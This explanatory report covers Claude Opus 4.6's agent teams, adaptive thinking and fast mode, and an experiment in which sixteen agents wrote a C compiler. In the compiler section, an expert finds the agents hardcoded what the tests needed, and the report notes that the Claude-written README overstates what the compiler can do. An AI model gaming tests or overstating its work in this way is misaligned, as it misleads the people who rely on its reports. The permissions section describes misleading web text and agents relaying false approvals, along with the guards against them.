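# Agent teams, adaptive thinking and fast mode in Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Code

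## What did Anthropic release in February 2026?

Anthropic, an American AI company, released the large language model Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, according to its *Release notes*. Three features for programmers came out the same day or two days later. Agent teams let several copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, work on one job together. Adaptive thinking lets the model determine how much to reason before it answers, and a related setting, the effort level, makes it reason more or less. Fast mode produces the same model's output faster, at a higher price. All three are relevant when a programmer gives an AI system a task with many steps, which it carries out over minutes or hours.

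### How a coding agent works

Unlike a chatbot that can only answer with text, a coding agent such as Claude Code can also open the files in a user's project, edit them and run commands on the user's computer. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a loop of gathering context, taking action and verifying the result. When a user asks for a fix to some failing tests, the agent might run the tests to see which ones fail, read the error messages, find and read the source files responsible, edit them, and run the tests again. It uses the result of each step to choose the next, and repeats the loop if the tests still fail. A hard job can take dozens of actions, and the user can interrupt at any point to correct the agent's course.

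The model does only the reasoning in this loop. The software around it is called the harness, which gives the model tools, instructions and memory and decides when the model runs. Claude Code is a harness, and the same Claude models also run inside other companies' harnesses.

Models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and Anthropic prices its models per million tokens (MTok). Anthropic launched Opus 4.6 at $5 per MTok of input (the text the model reads) and $25 per MTok of output (the text it writes), the same prices as its predecessor, Opus 4.5.

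The context window is the most text, in tokens, that a model can take into account at once. In a Claude Code session, it holds the user's messages, the files the agent has read, the output of the commands it has run and the project's standing instructions. The window fills up as the work goes on, so a long task can run out of room. A session can save room by starting a subagent, a helper for a single job. The subagent reads files in its own context window and returns only a summary, so the files don't take up space in the main session's window.

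Longer conversations also cost more, because the model keeps no memory between requests and the harness has to resend the whole conversation at every step. With prompt caching, Anthropic stores text the model has already processed and charges less when later requests reuse it. For Opus 4.6, the cached rate was $0.50 per million tokens, a tenth of the normal input price, according to the deeplearning.ai article *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*. At that rate, reading a 100,000-token conversation from the cache costs 5 cents per step instead of 50. Claude Code handles caching automatically, though Anthropic's *Claude Code Docs* warn that switching models mid-session causes a slow, uncached turn.

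Extended thinking is reasoning text that the model writes before or between its actions. Anthropic bills it as output. At $25 per million tokens, 10,000 tokens of thinking cost 25 cents, and an agent that thought that much at each of 100 steps would spend $25 on thinking alone. The older way to control this cost was the thinking budget, a fixed allowance of thinking tokens that the developer set in the request.

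### The releases of 5 and 7 February

Anthropic sells its models in several forms, and the February features were spread across more than one of them. Developers use the API (application programming interface) to send requests to Claude from their own programs, and they pay by the token. Claude Code is a finished product that sends such requests for its user. Some of the features were labeled "beta" or "research preview", which means that Anthropic might still change them.

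| Feature | Where it belongs | Release | Label at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent teams | Claude Code | 5 February | Research preview |
| Adaptive thinking | API, adopted by Claude Code | 5 February | None |
| Four effort levels | API, adopted by Claude Code | 5 February | None |
| Context compaction | API | 5 February | Beta |
| 1M-token context window | API | 5 February | Beta |
| 128k-token outputs | API | 5 February | None |
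| Fast mode | Claude Code and API | 7 February | Research preview |

Agent teams were meant to speed up work that a single agent would do in sequence. A single agent reviewing forty files reads them one after another, and its context window fills with their contents. A team can split the files up and read them in parallel. Subagents could already do some of this, but they report only to the session that started them. According to heise online's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 4.6 with Agent Teams*, the members of a team are full Claude Code sessions that share a task list and can message one another. Anthropic's own announcement, however, used "subagent" for a member of a team. The feature was off unless the user set an experimental option, and each member added its own token costs.

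At launch, Anthropic recommended agent teams for tasks that split into independent, read-heavy work, such as codebase reviews. An Anthropic spokesperson gave VentureBeat a more ambitious example, with one agent on the frontend (the part of a program that its users see), one on the API that serves it and one on the migration, each owning its piece and coordinating with the others. That case is much harder, and the written advice did not cover it. Agents that only read are unlikely to damage one another's work, but these three would all be writing connected parts of a program, which breaks if one agent renames something that another relies on.

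Before adaptive thinking, a developer had to set the thinking budget without knowing how difficult each request would be. In an agent's loop, the same budget might cover steps as different as opening a file and working out why two parts of a program block each other. A small budget could cut the hard step short, while a large one left the model free to deliberate over the easy one. With adaptive thinking, the model decides how much to think for each request. Anthropic described the earlier arrangement as a choice between on and off, which leaves out the budget. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.6* (2026) described the budget as a confusing number that developers could now stop setting, and expected adaptive thinking to replace the old mode in future models.

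Developers could still set the effort level to low, medium, high or max, with high as the default. At high, the model thinks when thinking looks useful, and at lower levels it is more selective. Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 4.6 was prone to overthinking. The model often reasoned longer and rechecked its reasoning more carefully, which helped on hard problems but added cost and delay on simple ones. Anthropic recommended lowering the effort to medium in those cases. Artificial Analysis ranked Opus 4.6 first on its Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests, but the model used 58 million output tokens, compared with 29 million for Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.6 run was at max effort, above the default, so ordinary users probably saw a smaller increase.

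Fast mode followed on 7 February and was meant to reduce the time programmers spend waiting for output. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *7th February 2026*, reported that users could turn it on by typing /fast in Claude Code, at six times the normal price, and that Anthropic's teams had been building with a version of Opus 4.6 that was 2.5 times faster. On the same day, GitHub's *Fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 is now in preview* (2026) announced a gradual rollout to enterprise customers of Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, with output "up to 2.5x faster".

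Fast mode runs the same model in a configuration that favors speed over cost. Anthropic's *Fast mode* recommends it for rapid iteration and live debugging, where a person is waiting for each reply. It recommends standard speed for long autonomous tasks, which makes fast mode the only one of the three features that Anthropic steers away from such work.

### More room for long tasks

Three less prominent items in the launch more directly affect how long an agent can keep working. The first, context compaction, replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary when the conversation nears a threshold that the developer can set. The task can then continue past the point at which the context window would have filled up. Anthropic's chat apps had summarized long conversations since November 2025, and the launch brought the technique to developers who build their own agents on the API. Claude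 Code also compacts its sessions. Anthropic warns that its summaries keep the user's requests and key pieces of code but may lose detailed instructions from early in the conversation. It advises users to put lasting rules in CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions that Claude Code loads in every session.

The larger context window delayed the need for any of this. Opus 4.6 could take in 1 million tokens, five times as many as Opus 4.5. It was the first Opus model to do so, though recent models in Anthropic's cheaper Sonnet line already could. For prompts above 200,000 tokens, the price rose to $10 per million input tokens and $37.50 per million output tokens. A developer with a long task could therefore either pay more to keep the whole record in context or let compaction discard some of it.

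A large context window is of little use if the model loses track of its contents, a problem programmers call context rot. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 scored 76% and the older Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5% on a test of retrieving eight items hidden in about a million tokens of text.

The third item was a higher output limit. Opus 4.6 could write up to 128,000 tokens in one response, twice as many as Opus 4.5, so a program could get a very large piece of code with one request instead of several.

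### What else was new, and what is current now

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and its accompanying features on 5 February, three days after OpenAI released a desktop app for its rival coding agent, Codex. OpenAI also released an updated model, GPT-5.3 Codex, at almost the same time as Opus 4.6. If a programmer's long tasks went better in mid-February, the cause could have been the new model, its larger context window, a team of agents or a competitor's product. Anyone who upgraded on 5 February changed several of these at once, so before-and-after accounts from that month are hard to interpret.

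Anthropic released Sonnet 4.6 on 17 February. Four more Opus models followed that year: 4.7 in April, 4.8 in May, 5 in July and 5.5 in September. In June, Anthropic also introduced a new line, Fable, for the most demanding work.

As of December 2026, the current models are Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Announcements* date to 9 November, and Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, all from September and October. Anthropic's *Models overview* suggests starting with Opus 5.5 for most work. Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, a fifth less than Opus 4.6 cost at launch. Fable 5.2 costs twice as much as Opus 5.5. All four models have the 1M-token window and adaptive thinking, which is always on in Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* still lists Opus 4.6 as active, with retirement no sooner than 5 February 2027.

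## How does a team of Claude agents divide and coordinate work?

An agent team consists of a lead, its teammates, a shared task list and a mailbox for each agent. The lead is the Claude Code session the user is already talking to. It decides how to split the job and starts the teammates, which are additional Claude Code sessions. The agents then coordinate through ordinary files on the user's computer, with one set for tasks and another for messages.

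Anthropic has changed parts of the agent teams feature since February 2026, but its manual, *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, still carried a warning in October that the feature was experimental.

### Starting a team

A user turns on agent teams by setting the environment variable CLAUDE_CODE_EXPERIMENTAL_AGENT_TEAMS to 1, in the terminal or in Claude Code's settings file, and then asks for teammates in plain language. In one of Anthropic's sample prompts, the user describes a planned command-line tool and asks for one teammate to consider user experience, one to consider technical architecture, and one to play devil's advocate. The user can specify the number of teammates and the model each runs on, or leave both to Claude.

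The lead uses the same tool to start teammates and subagents. With agent teams on, the call normally starts a teammate if the lead names the new agent. If the lead doesn't name it, the call starts a subagent. Claude Code doesn't ask the user to confirm either kind of call.

With the setting on, a subagent becomes a teammate if Claude names it, which Claude sometimes does on its own initiative so that it can message the subagent later. Users can therefore end up with a team they didn't ask for, and teammates use more tokens than subagents. Claude may also start subagents when the user wanted a team, in which case Anthropic suggests asking again and explicitly requesting an agent team. Both kinds of agent appear in the same panel, so the panel alone doesn't show which the user got.

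Teams form only in interactive sessions, where a person is at the terminal. When a script runs Claude Code in non-interactive mode, a named agent runs as an ordinary subagent, even if the agent teams setting is on. A company therefore can't use agent teams for jobs that a script runs every night.

By default, all teammates run inside the lead's terminal window, which Anthropic calls in-process mode. The user selects a teammate with the arrow keys, presses Enter to see what it is doing, and can type instructions to it without going through the lead. Users of the terminal programs tmux and iTerm2 can instead give each teammate its own pane and watch them side by side.

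A teammate runs on the lead's model unless the user's prompt, a role definition or a setting specifies another. A role definition is a file that describes a reusable kind of agent, such as a security reviewer, with its instructions and the tools it may use. The same file works for subagents and teammates. In-process teammates always keep the messaging tool, even if the definition leaves it out, because they need it to take part in the team.

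### What a teammate knows at the start

A new teammate loads the same things as any other Claude Code session in that project: the CLAUDE.md file of project instructions, and the user's connections to outside tools and skills (reusable sets of instructions). It also receives a spawn prompt, the instructions the lead writes for it. It does not receive the lead's conversation.

A teammate doesn't receive the lead's conversation with the user. If the user has told the lead which fixes for a bug have failed, which customer reported it, and which file nobody should touch, a teammate gets those details only if the lead includes them in the spawn prompt or the user has put them in CLAUDE.md. This is why Anthropic's sample prompt for a security reviewer is detailed. It includes the folder to review, what to focus on, how the program stores its login tokens, and an instruction to rate the severity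 of each problem.

Starting without the conversation also leaves a teammate's context window almost empty, so it has room for the files it needs and doesn't have to reread a long discussion at every step. However, the quality of its work then depends heavily on how well the lead briefs it. The software engineer Osmani makes a related point about the user's instructions in *Claude Code Swarms*. He says that a request like "build me an app" wastes tokens while the agents struggle without direction, whereas five clearly defined pieces of a program with a written specification tend to come out well.

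### The task list

The lead breaks the job into tasks and writes them to a list that every member of the team can read. Each task is pending, in progress or completed. A task can depend on other tasks, and no teammate can claim it until all of those are complete. When a teammate completes a task, Claude Code automatically unblocks any task that was waiting only for that one.

The lead can assign a task to a particular teammate, which makes sense if that teammate has already read the relevant files. Otherwise, a teammate that finishes its task takes the next one that has no owner and no incomplete dependencies. The lead then doesn't have to predict how long each task will take, because teammates that finish early take on more tasks.

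Claude Code uses file locking to keep two teammates that finish at the same moment from claiming the same task. While one teammate is claiming a task, the other has to wait, and by the time it gets access, the task has an owner. The lock doesn't stop teammates with different tasks from editing the same source file.

Anthropic recommends tasks that produce a definite result, such as a function, a test file or a review. If tasks are too small, the agents spend more effort coordinating than they save. If they are too large, a teammate can work for a long time in the wrong direction before anyone notices. Anthropic suggests five or six tasks per teammate, which also lets the lead reassign work when a teammate gets stuck.

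Some Claude Code sessions lack the tools for reading and updating tasks. Agents in those sessions coordinate through messages alone.

### Messages and idle notifications

Each agent's mailbox is a file in the team's folder. When one agent messages another, Claude Code adds an entry to the recipient's file and then delivers the message automatically, so the lead doesn't have to keep checking for messages. If Claude Code can't write to the file, for example because the disk is full, the sender gets an error.

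Claude Code also checks each entry when it reads a mailbox and removes any that don't fit the message format. The release notes in *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.207*, from July 2026, list a fix for a crash loop that a malformed message to a teammate could cause.

Any teammate can message any other by name, and can find the names in a file that lists the team's members. To reach everyone, it has to send each teammate a separate message. Teammates don't see one another's conversations, so if one discovers that a function behaves strangely, the others learn of it only if it messages them or writes it in a file they read.

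When a teammate finishes and stops, Claude Code automatically sends the lead an idle notification that includes the teammate's final answer. If the teammate stopped because of an error in Anthropic's API, the notification includes that reason and the error text. An idle teammate keeps running and resumes work when it receives a new message.

Because teammates can message each other directly, they can do more than split up the work. In one of Anthropic's examples, an app exits after one message instead of staying connected, and five teammates each investigate a different explanation and try to disprove the others'. Anthropic reasons that a single agent tends to stop looking once it finds a plausible cause, and that a theory that survives the debate is much more likely to be right. That is plausible, but the manual gives no test results to support it. The five teammates also run on the same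 model by default, so they may share blind spots.

### A worked example

Suppose a user asks the lead to add discount codes to an online shop. The lead starts three teammates, A, B and C, and writes six tasks, two of which depend on others. The times are invented to make the order easy to follow.

| Task | Depends on | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Store the codes in the database | Nothing | 10 minutes |
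| 2. Calculate the discounted price | Nothing | 15 minutes |
| 3. Add a box for the code to the checkout page | Nothing | 25 minutes |
| 4. Write a help page | Nothing | 10 minutes |
| 5. Build the API endpoint that checks a code | Tasks 1 and 2 | 15 minutes |
| 6. Test a complete purchase | Tasks 3 and 5 | 10 minutes |

If the teammates claim tasks for themselves, the work could go like this:

| Minute | What happens |
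|---|---|
| 0 | A claims task 1, B claims task 2 and C claims task 3. |
| 10 | A completes task 1. Task 5 still needs task 2, so A claims task 4. |
| 15 | B completes task 2, which unblocks task 5. B claims it. |
| 20 | A completes task 4. Only task 6 has no owner, and no one can claim it yet, so A goes idle. |
| 25 | C completes task 3. Task 6 still needs task 5, so C goes idle too. |
| 30 | B completes task 5, which unblocks task 6. B claims it. |
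| 40 | B completes task 6 and goes idle. The lead combines the results. |

One agent would need 85 minutes to do the same tasks in sequence. The team needs 40, plus the time the lead spends planning and combining the results. A fourth teammate would not make the team faster, because tasks 2, 5 and 6 must be done in that order and take 40 minutes in total. The lead could give task 6 to C instead of B, since C is free and knows the checkout page, but the team would not finish any sooner.

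The dependencies don't capture everything the teammates need to agree on. From minute 15 to minute 25, B is building the endpoint that receives the code while C is building the page that sends it. If C's page sends the code under the name "coupon" and B's endpoint expects "discount", both tasks can be marked completed and the purchase will still fail. B and C can prevent this with a single message, or the lead can specify the name in both spawn prompts. Otherwise the mismatch shows up in task 6.

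Suppose B finishes the endpoint at minute 30 but doesn't mark task 5 as complete, which Anthropic lists as a known problem with agent teams. Task 5 stays in progress, so task 6 stays blocked and all three teammates sit idle. The lead receives B's idle notification with a final answer, in which B presumably reports that the endpoint works. If the lead compares that answer with the task list, it can tell B to update task 5, and B or another teammate can then start task 6.

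If the lead misses it, the team waits until the user notices. Anthropic also warns that the lead might decide too early that the job is finished, and then nobody tests the purchase. When a task is stuck, Anthropic advises checking whether the work is really done, then either correcting the status by hand or having the lead nudge the teammate.

At the end, the user can ask the lead to shut the teammates down. The lead sends each teammate a shutdown request, which it can accept or refuse with an explanation. A teammate that accepts finishes its current request or command before shutting down, which can take a while. When the lead's session ends, Claude Code deletes the folder with the team's settings but keeps the task list on the computer so that a resumed session still has its tasks.

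### How a team differs from a group of subagents

A lead could also have given the first four tasks in the example to subagents, which can run in parallel too.

| | Subagents | Agent team |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Own window, usually without the main conversation | Own window, without the lead's conversation |
| Communication | Return a result to the agent that started them, with some messaging in later versions | Message one another, the lead and the user |
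| Coordination | The main agent hands out all the work | Shared task list, with self-claiming |
| Cost | Lower, because mainly a summary returns to the main window | Higher, because each teammate is a full session |

Subagents and teammates both start without the user's conversation and rely on a briefing. The exception is a fork, a subagent that inherits the whole conversation so far. Agent teams have no equivalent.

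In February, agent teams differed from subagents mainly in communication. Early users' accounts, such as alexop.dev's *Claude Code Agent Teams*, said the fundamental limitation of subagents was that they could not talk to each other. In the online shop example, a subagent building the endpoint could not have asked another what the field was called. The main agent would have had to settle the name in advance, or collect both results and fix any mismatch.

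Later versions narrowed the gap between subagents and teammates. By November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a subagent with the messaging tool could receive a list of the other named agents in its session and send them messages. This change has limited effect because Claude names subagents when agent teams are on, and in an interactive session a named subagent usually becomes a teammate anyway. The exceptions mostly occur in scripted sessions or when Claude asks for an isolated copy of the project.

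Since the first week of August 2026, Claude has also been able to send messages between separate sessions that the user started, using the same tool as for subagents and teammates (Anthropic, *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026*, 2026). Messaging is therefore no longer unique to agent teams, which are still distinguished by combining a lead that supervises full sessions with a task list that they share.

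Subagents can start further subagents, up to three layers below the main conversation, whereas teammates can't start other teammates. Each subagent can also work in a worktree, a separate copy of the project's files managed by the version-control program Git. This keeps subagents from overwriting each other's edits when several change code at once. Teammates are better able to discuss their changes, but Anthropic states that agent teams don't isolate them in this way.

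Anthropic recommends subagents when only the result matters and teams when the agents need to share findings or challenge one another. For tasks that must be done in sequence, or that involve many edits to one file, it recommends a single session or subagents. According to the manual, a team isn't worth the extra cost for routine tasks.

### What the user still controls

Claude Code normally asks for permission before an agent does something that could cause harm, such as running an unfamiliar command. When a teammate needs permission, the prompt appears in the lead's session and the user answers it there. Prompts from several teammates can pile up, so Anthropic suggests approving common operations in advance.

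How often the prompts appear depends on the permission mode. Teammates start in the lead's mode, except for a strict mode that allows only pre-approved tools. If the user starts the lead with permission checks off, every teammate also runs without them. The user can't choose a different mode for a single teammate beforehand but can change it once the teammate is running, for example to restrict it more than the lead.

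In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default. In this mode, a classifier automatically checks what an agent is about to do, which replaces most permission prompts. Users with default settings therefore see fewer of a team's actions before they happen than they did in February.

On 6 November, Anthropic (2026) added another option, which makes Claude Code deny any action that would otherwise wait for the user's permission. The agent then continues without that action. The setting also applies to teammates, so a team can keep working while the user is away, though it may have to skip steps that need approval.

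#### Why one agent can't approve another's action

An agent might wrongly tell another that the user has approved a risky command, because it misunderstood the user or read a web page with text designed to mislead it. Claude Code therefore labels every message from another agent as coming from a Claude session, not the user. A teammate can't answer a permission prompt or give consent on the user's behalf. If Claude Code has denied a teammate an action, that teammate isn't allowed to ask another to do it instead.

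In auto mode, the classifier also treats a relayed claim of approval as untrusted, and it reviews each message before delivery and can block it. These rules limit what a message can authorize, but a teammate can still act on another teammate's mistaken account of how the code works.

#### Hooks

A user can also check a team's work with hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at certain moments. Three of them apply to teams:

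- TaskCreated runs when an agent adds a task. The hook can block the task and explain why.
- TaskCompleted runs when an agent marks a task as complete. The hook can refuse, and the task stays open.
- TeammateIdle runs when a teammate is about to stop. The hook can send feedback and keep it working.

In the online shop, a TaskCompleted hook could run the program's tests and keep task 5 open while any of them fail. The hook would never run if B didn't mark the task as complete, but a TeammateIdle hook could catch that case by checking for tasks that B had started and not closed. Although these hooks check only what the user has written into them, they are more dependable than an instruction to "always run the tests", because Claude Code runs them whether or not the model follows the instruction.

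#### Plans that nobody reviews

For risky work, a user can have a teammate plan before it makes changes. The user puts the lead into plan mode and then asks for the teammate. The teammate can read files but not edit them while it plans. When its plan is ready, it sends the lead a request for approval.

In the version that Anthropic documented in October, Claude Code approves this request as soon as it arrives. The lead doesn't review the plan, and the user gets no separate prompt. The notes in *From Tasks to Swarms* describe an early design in which the lead could respond by approving or rejecting a plan before the teammate began coding.

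The planning step still has some value because it makes the teammate read the code before changing anything. The usual permission checks also still apply to the teammate's later edits and commands. But a user who sees "plan approval" could easily assume that someone has looked at the plan. Anyone who wants to read it before the teammate starts building has to arrange that separately, for example by asking only for a written plan and telling the teammate to build it later.

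### Known limits

The most serious limit for programming work is that teammates share one set of files, so one can overwrite another's changes if both edit the same file. The task list doesn't prevent this, and Anthropic tells users to give each teammate different files. That is easy when one teammate is writing a help page and another a database function. It is harder when a feature requires changes to a file that many parts of the program use, such as a central list of settings. It may be better to leave such a file to one teammate.

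If the user closes a session and resumes it later, Claude Code restores the lead's conversation but not the in-process teammates. Rewinding a session to an earlier point doesn't restore them either. After a resume, the lead may try to message agents that no longer exist, and the user has to tell it to start new ones. The task list and any files the teammates saved are kept, but anything a teammate learned and didn't write down is lost.

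The other limits concern how a team can be organized:

- A session has exactly one team, and two sessions can't share one.
- Teammates can't start teammates of their own. They can start subagents, but an in-process teammate can't leave those running in the background.
- The session that starts the team remains its lead. The user can't promote a teammate.
- Teammates sometimes stop after an error instead of recovering. The user then has to give them new instructions or have the lead start a replacement.
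- The lead sometimes begins doing the tasks itself instead of waiting for its teammates.

Agent teams can shorten a long job, but Anthropic advises against leaving a team unattended for long because the risk of wasted effort grows. As it did at launch, Anthropic recommends reviews and research to newcomers.

### How the feature changed after February

The basic design has been stable since launch, when heise online described a lead session and self-assigned tasks. Most later changes have been fixes and simplifications.

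The first version of agent teams had basic faults. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) for 6 February, a day after launch, lists a fix that let teammates in tmux panes send and receive messages. Until 17 February, teammates could fail for customers who used Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. Until 18 February, Claude Code started teammates without applying the model the user had chosen in a role definition. The 6 February update also added the TaskCompleted and TeammateIdle hooks.

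An update on 5 March fixed a bug that sometimes let teammates accidentally start teammates of their own, which the design doesn't allow. On 10 March, Anthropic fixed a bug in which teammates did not use the lead's model. Several updates in February and March also fixed memory leaks, in which Claude Code held on to data it no longer needed. These leaks matter most in long sessions with many agents.

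These dates affect how much weight early reports deserve. A user who tried agent teams in the first two weeks may have run into a bug that has since disappeared, or tested a teammate running a different model from the one they selected.

Anthropic also simplified how teams start and end. *From Tasks to Swarms* recorded an early design in which Claude created a named team with one tool and removed it with another. By October, Claude Code set up the team's files automatically at the start of each session and cleaned up at the end. The early version also had a broadcast message that reached every teammate, which the notes called expensive. The October manual instead tells agents to send one message per recipient.

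Since 5 October, the TeammateIdle hook no longer runs when one of a teammate's subagents stops, so a hook meant for the teammate doesn't interrupt them. Since 3 November, a teammate on a different model from the lead's uses the effort level saved for its own model, or that model's default, instead of the lead's level. Before that, a lead at high effort passed the setting on to its teammates by default, even those the user had put on a cheaper model.

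## What did sixteen agents building a C compiler show?

On the day Anthropic released Opus 4.6, it also published *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, in which Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at the company, describes having 16 copies of the model write a C compiler from scratch. This was a much bigger job than most users would give a coding agent.

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. Linux is mostly C code, and programmers usually compile it with GCC, a free compiler first released in 1987. Carlini asked the agents for a C compiler, written in the language Rust, that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. This kind of project suits agents because a script can do much of the checking by compiling a program, running it and comparing the output with the right answer.

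Over two weeks, the agents ran nearly 2,000 Claude Code sessions and produced about 100,000 lines of Rust. They read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, at a cost of just under $20,000, or roughly $10 per session and 20 cents per line. They wrote 1,400 tokens for every line in the finished compiler, far more than a line of code contains, so most of the output must have been reasoning, commands, documentation and code that the agents later replaced.

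Carlini doesn't itemize the bill. The tokens he lists would cost $13,500 at Opus 4.6's launch prices. Charges for caching or for very long prompts might account for the rest of the bill.

The project ran for two weeks, but the average session lasted less than three hours if all 16 agents worked around the clock. The work could continue only because each new session started from the files that earlier ones had left.

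### A loop, a shared repository and text files

Claude Code normally stops partway through a long job and waits for the user. Carlini's harness removed that pause with a short script that started a new session with the same prompt whenever the last one ended. The prompt told Claude to break the problem into small pieces, keep track of its work, choose the next step and continue until the result was perfect. The loop had no stopping condition, but one agent ended its loop by accidentally killing the process that ran it.

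Each agent worked in its own container, an isolated environment that protects the rest of the computer. This mattered because the script also turned off Claude Code's permission checks. The agents shared their work through a repository managed by Git, and each went through the same cycle:

1. The agent copies the current project from the shared repository into its container.
2. It claims a task by adding a text file to a folder called current_tasks. An agent working on C's "if" statements might add parse_if_statement.txt. When another agent has already claimed that task, Git doesn't let the later claim through, and the agent has to find something else to do.
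3. It writes and tests the code in its own copy.
4. It fetches the other agents' changes, merges them with its own, sends the result to the shared repository and deletes the text file.
5. The session ends, and the loop starts a new one in a fresh container.

Two agents often changed the same lines, causing merge conflicts, but Claude could usually resolve them. Starting every session with no memory of the others was a bigger handicap, so Carlini told the agents to keep extensive README files and progress notes. An agent stuck on a bug often wrote down the fixes that had already failed.

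The experiment did not test Claude Code's agent teams feature, although Carlini called this arrangement "agent teams" and Anthropic released the feature the same day. Edwards (2026), in *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler*, also introduced the experiment alongside the multi-agent tools that Anthropic and OpenAI had shipped that week. Unlike the feature, Carlini's harness had no lead to assign work and no way for agents to message each other. It ran Claude Code from a script, a mode in which the product can't form a team, according to Anthropic's later documentation. It also gave each agent a separate copy of the code, whereas teammates in the product edit one shared set of files.

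Most agents took whatever looked like the next obvious problem, but Carlini gave a few of them ongoing jobs. One merged duplicate code, since models often rewrite functions that already exist, and another criticized the design from the point of view of a Rust developer. Others worked on documentation, the compiler's own speed and the speed of the programs it produced.

### Why all sixteen got stuck on Linux

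At first the work was easy to divide because the test suites contained hundreds of independent tests, and each agent could pick a different failing one. When the pass rate reached 99%, each agent moved on to a different small open-source program, such as the database SQLite or the programming language Lua.

The kernel could not be split up this way because it works only as a whole. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and then overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents were no more useful than one.

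Carlini solved this with a new test script that compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug wasn't in the files Claude's compiler had compiled. If it failed, the script could compile some of those files with GCC instead and try again.

Suppose a kernel has 16 files, and Claude's compiler mistranslates files 3 and 11. An agent that compiles everything with Claude's compiler gets a crash, and so does every other agent. With the new script, three agents might proceed like this:

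| Agent | Files given to Claude's compiler | Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 6, 9, 14 | Crash | The bug is in one of these four |
| A | 3, 9 | Crash | It is in 3 or 9 |
| A | 3 | Crash | It is in 3 |
| B | 1, 8, 11, 15 | Crash | The bug is in one of these four |
| B | 1, 8 | Works | It is in 11 or 15 |
| B | 11 | Crash | It is in 11 |
| C | 2, 5, 12, 16 | Works | Agent C tries another four |

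After three builds each, A and B are fixing different bugs in different files. Because each build halves the number of suspect files, an agent could find one bad file among a thousand in about ten builds.

Halving fails when two files cause a problem only in combination. If files 7 and 10 each work when GCC compiles the other but crash together, the crash disappears when they are separated. Carlini still needed delta debugging to find such pairs. This method repeatedly removes different combinations of files from a failing set until it finds the smallest set that still fails.

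The trick depended on GCC, a finished compiler whose output can be mixed with that of Claude's compiler. Someone building a new product rarely has anything similar. The idea also came from Carlini, after the agents had failed to find a way to divide the work themselves.

### What the compiler could and couldn't do

The finished compiler could build a bootable Linux 6.9 for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors. It also compiled the databases SQLite, PostgreSQL and Redis, the video software FFmpeg and the game Doom. It passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including GCC's "torture" suite.

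Carlini had tried the same project with earlier Claude models. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. This suggests Opus 4.6 made a big difference, though Carlini doesn't say whether the earlier models had the same harness and tests.

Claude's compiler needed GCC to build part of Linux on x86. These processors start up in an old 16-bit mode, and Linux allows only 32 KB of code for that stage. Claude's compiler produced more than 60 KB, so it called GCC instead. On ARM and RISC-V, it could compile everything itself.

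A compiler's output has to pass through an assembler, which turns it into machine code, and a linker, which joins the pieces into one program. Claude's versions of these were still somewhat buggy, and Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration video. He tried hard to fix several of the compiler's limitations but wasn't fully successful. New features and bug fixes kept breaking things that had worked, and he concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of Opus's abilities.

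The README in Anthropic's *CCC — Claude's C Compiler* describes the project more favorably than Carlini's article does. It lists a complete assembler and linker for every supported processor and calls the compiler a drop-in replacement for GCC, which the article denies. Claude wrote all of the README except one paragraph, in which the human author recommends against using the code and warns that the documentation may contain false claims.

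On 8 February, *CCC vs GCC* (2026), an outside test, reported that Claude's compiler had compiled all 2,844 C files in a standard Linux 6.9 build without an error, but that the build then failed at linking with about 40,784 errors. The tester used GCC for the 16-bit code and for files already written in assembly language, but apparently used Claude's assembler for the compiled C. Carlini used GCC's assembler in his video, which may explain why his kernel worked.

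SQLite did run correctly in the same test, but a benchmark that took 10.3 seconds with GCC's optimizations turned off took more than two hours with Claude's compiler. The resulting figure of "737 times slower" is misleading as a general measure because one query took about 98% of that time. Without it, the slowdown was perhaps 10 to 15 times, and simple operations such as inserting rows took less than twice as long. According to the tester, the compiled code was slow because it kept moving variables between memory and registers, the few very fast storage slots inside a processor, instead of leaving them in registers.

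Other programs did better. Gnanasekaran's *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler* found that a small simulator built with Claude's compiler ran 2.76 times slower than with GCC's usual optimizations but 12% faster than with GCC unoptimized, so Carlini's statement that GCC always produces faster code, even without optimization, is slightly too harsh. Chips and Cheese's *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler*, a parody of AI enthusiasm with real measurements, reported an average performance loss of more than 70% compared with GCC on eight programs from SPEC CPU2017, a standard benchmark.

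### What compiler experts found in the code

Chris Lattner, who built the C compiler Clang, examined the source code and its history. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) called the compiler a competent textbook implementation, like something a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project. The first major commit laid out a classic compiler structure almost in one go, and the parts had excellent design documents. Lattner was impressed that the agents had kept a whole system coherent, rather than just writing good individual functions, but he saw nothing new in the design.

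Lattner called the code generator a "toy" and criticized the optimizer for rereading assembly text instead of using a structured internal form of the program. He also said the parser recovers poorly from errors. His most serious criticism was that the compiler seems not to read the system's header files, which describe the functions a program can use, and instead has the parts its tests need written into it. He took this as a sign that the agents had worked toward passing tests and that the compiler wouldn't do well on other code.

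An early bug report supports him. Users with fresh installations of Fedora and Ubuntu couldn't compile the "Hello world" example from the README, because the compiler didn't find two standard header files.

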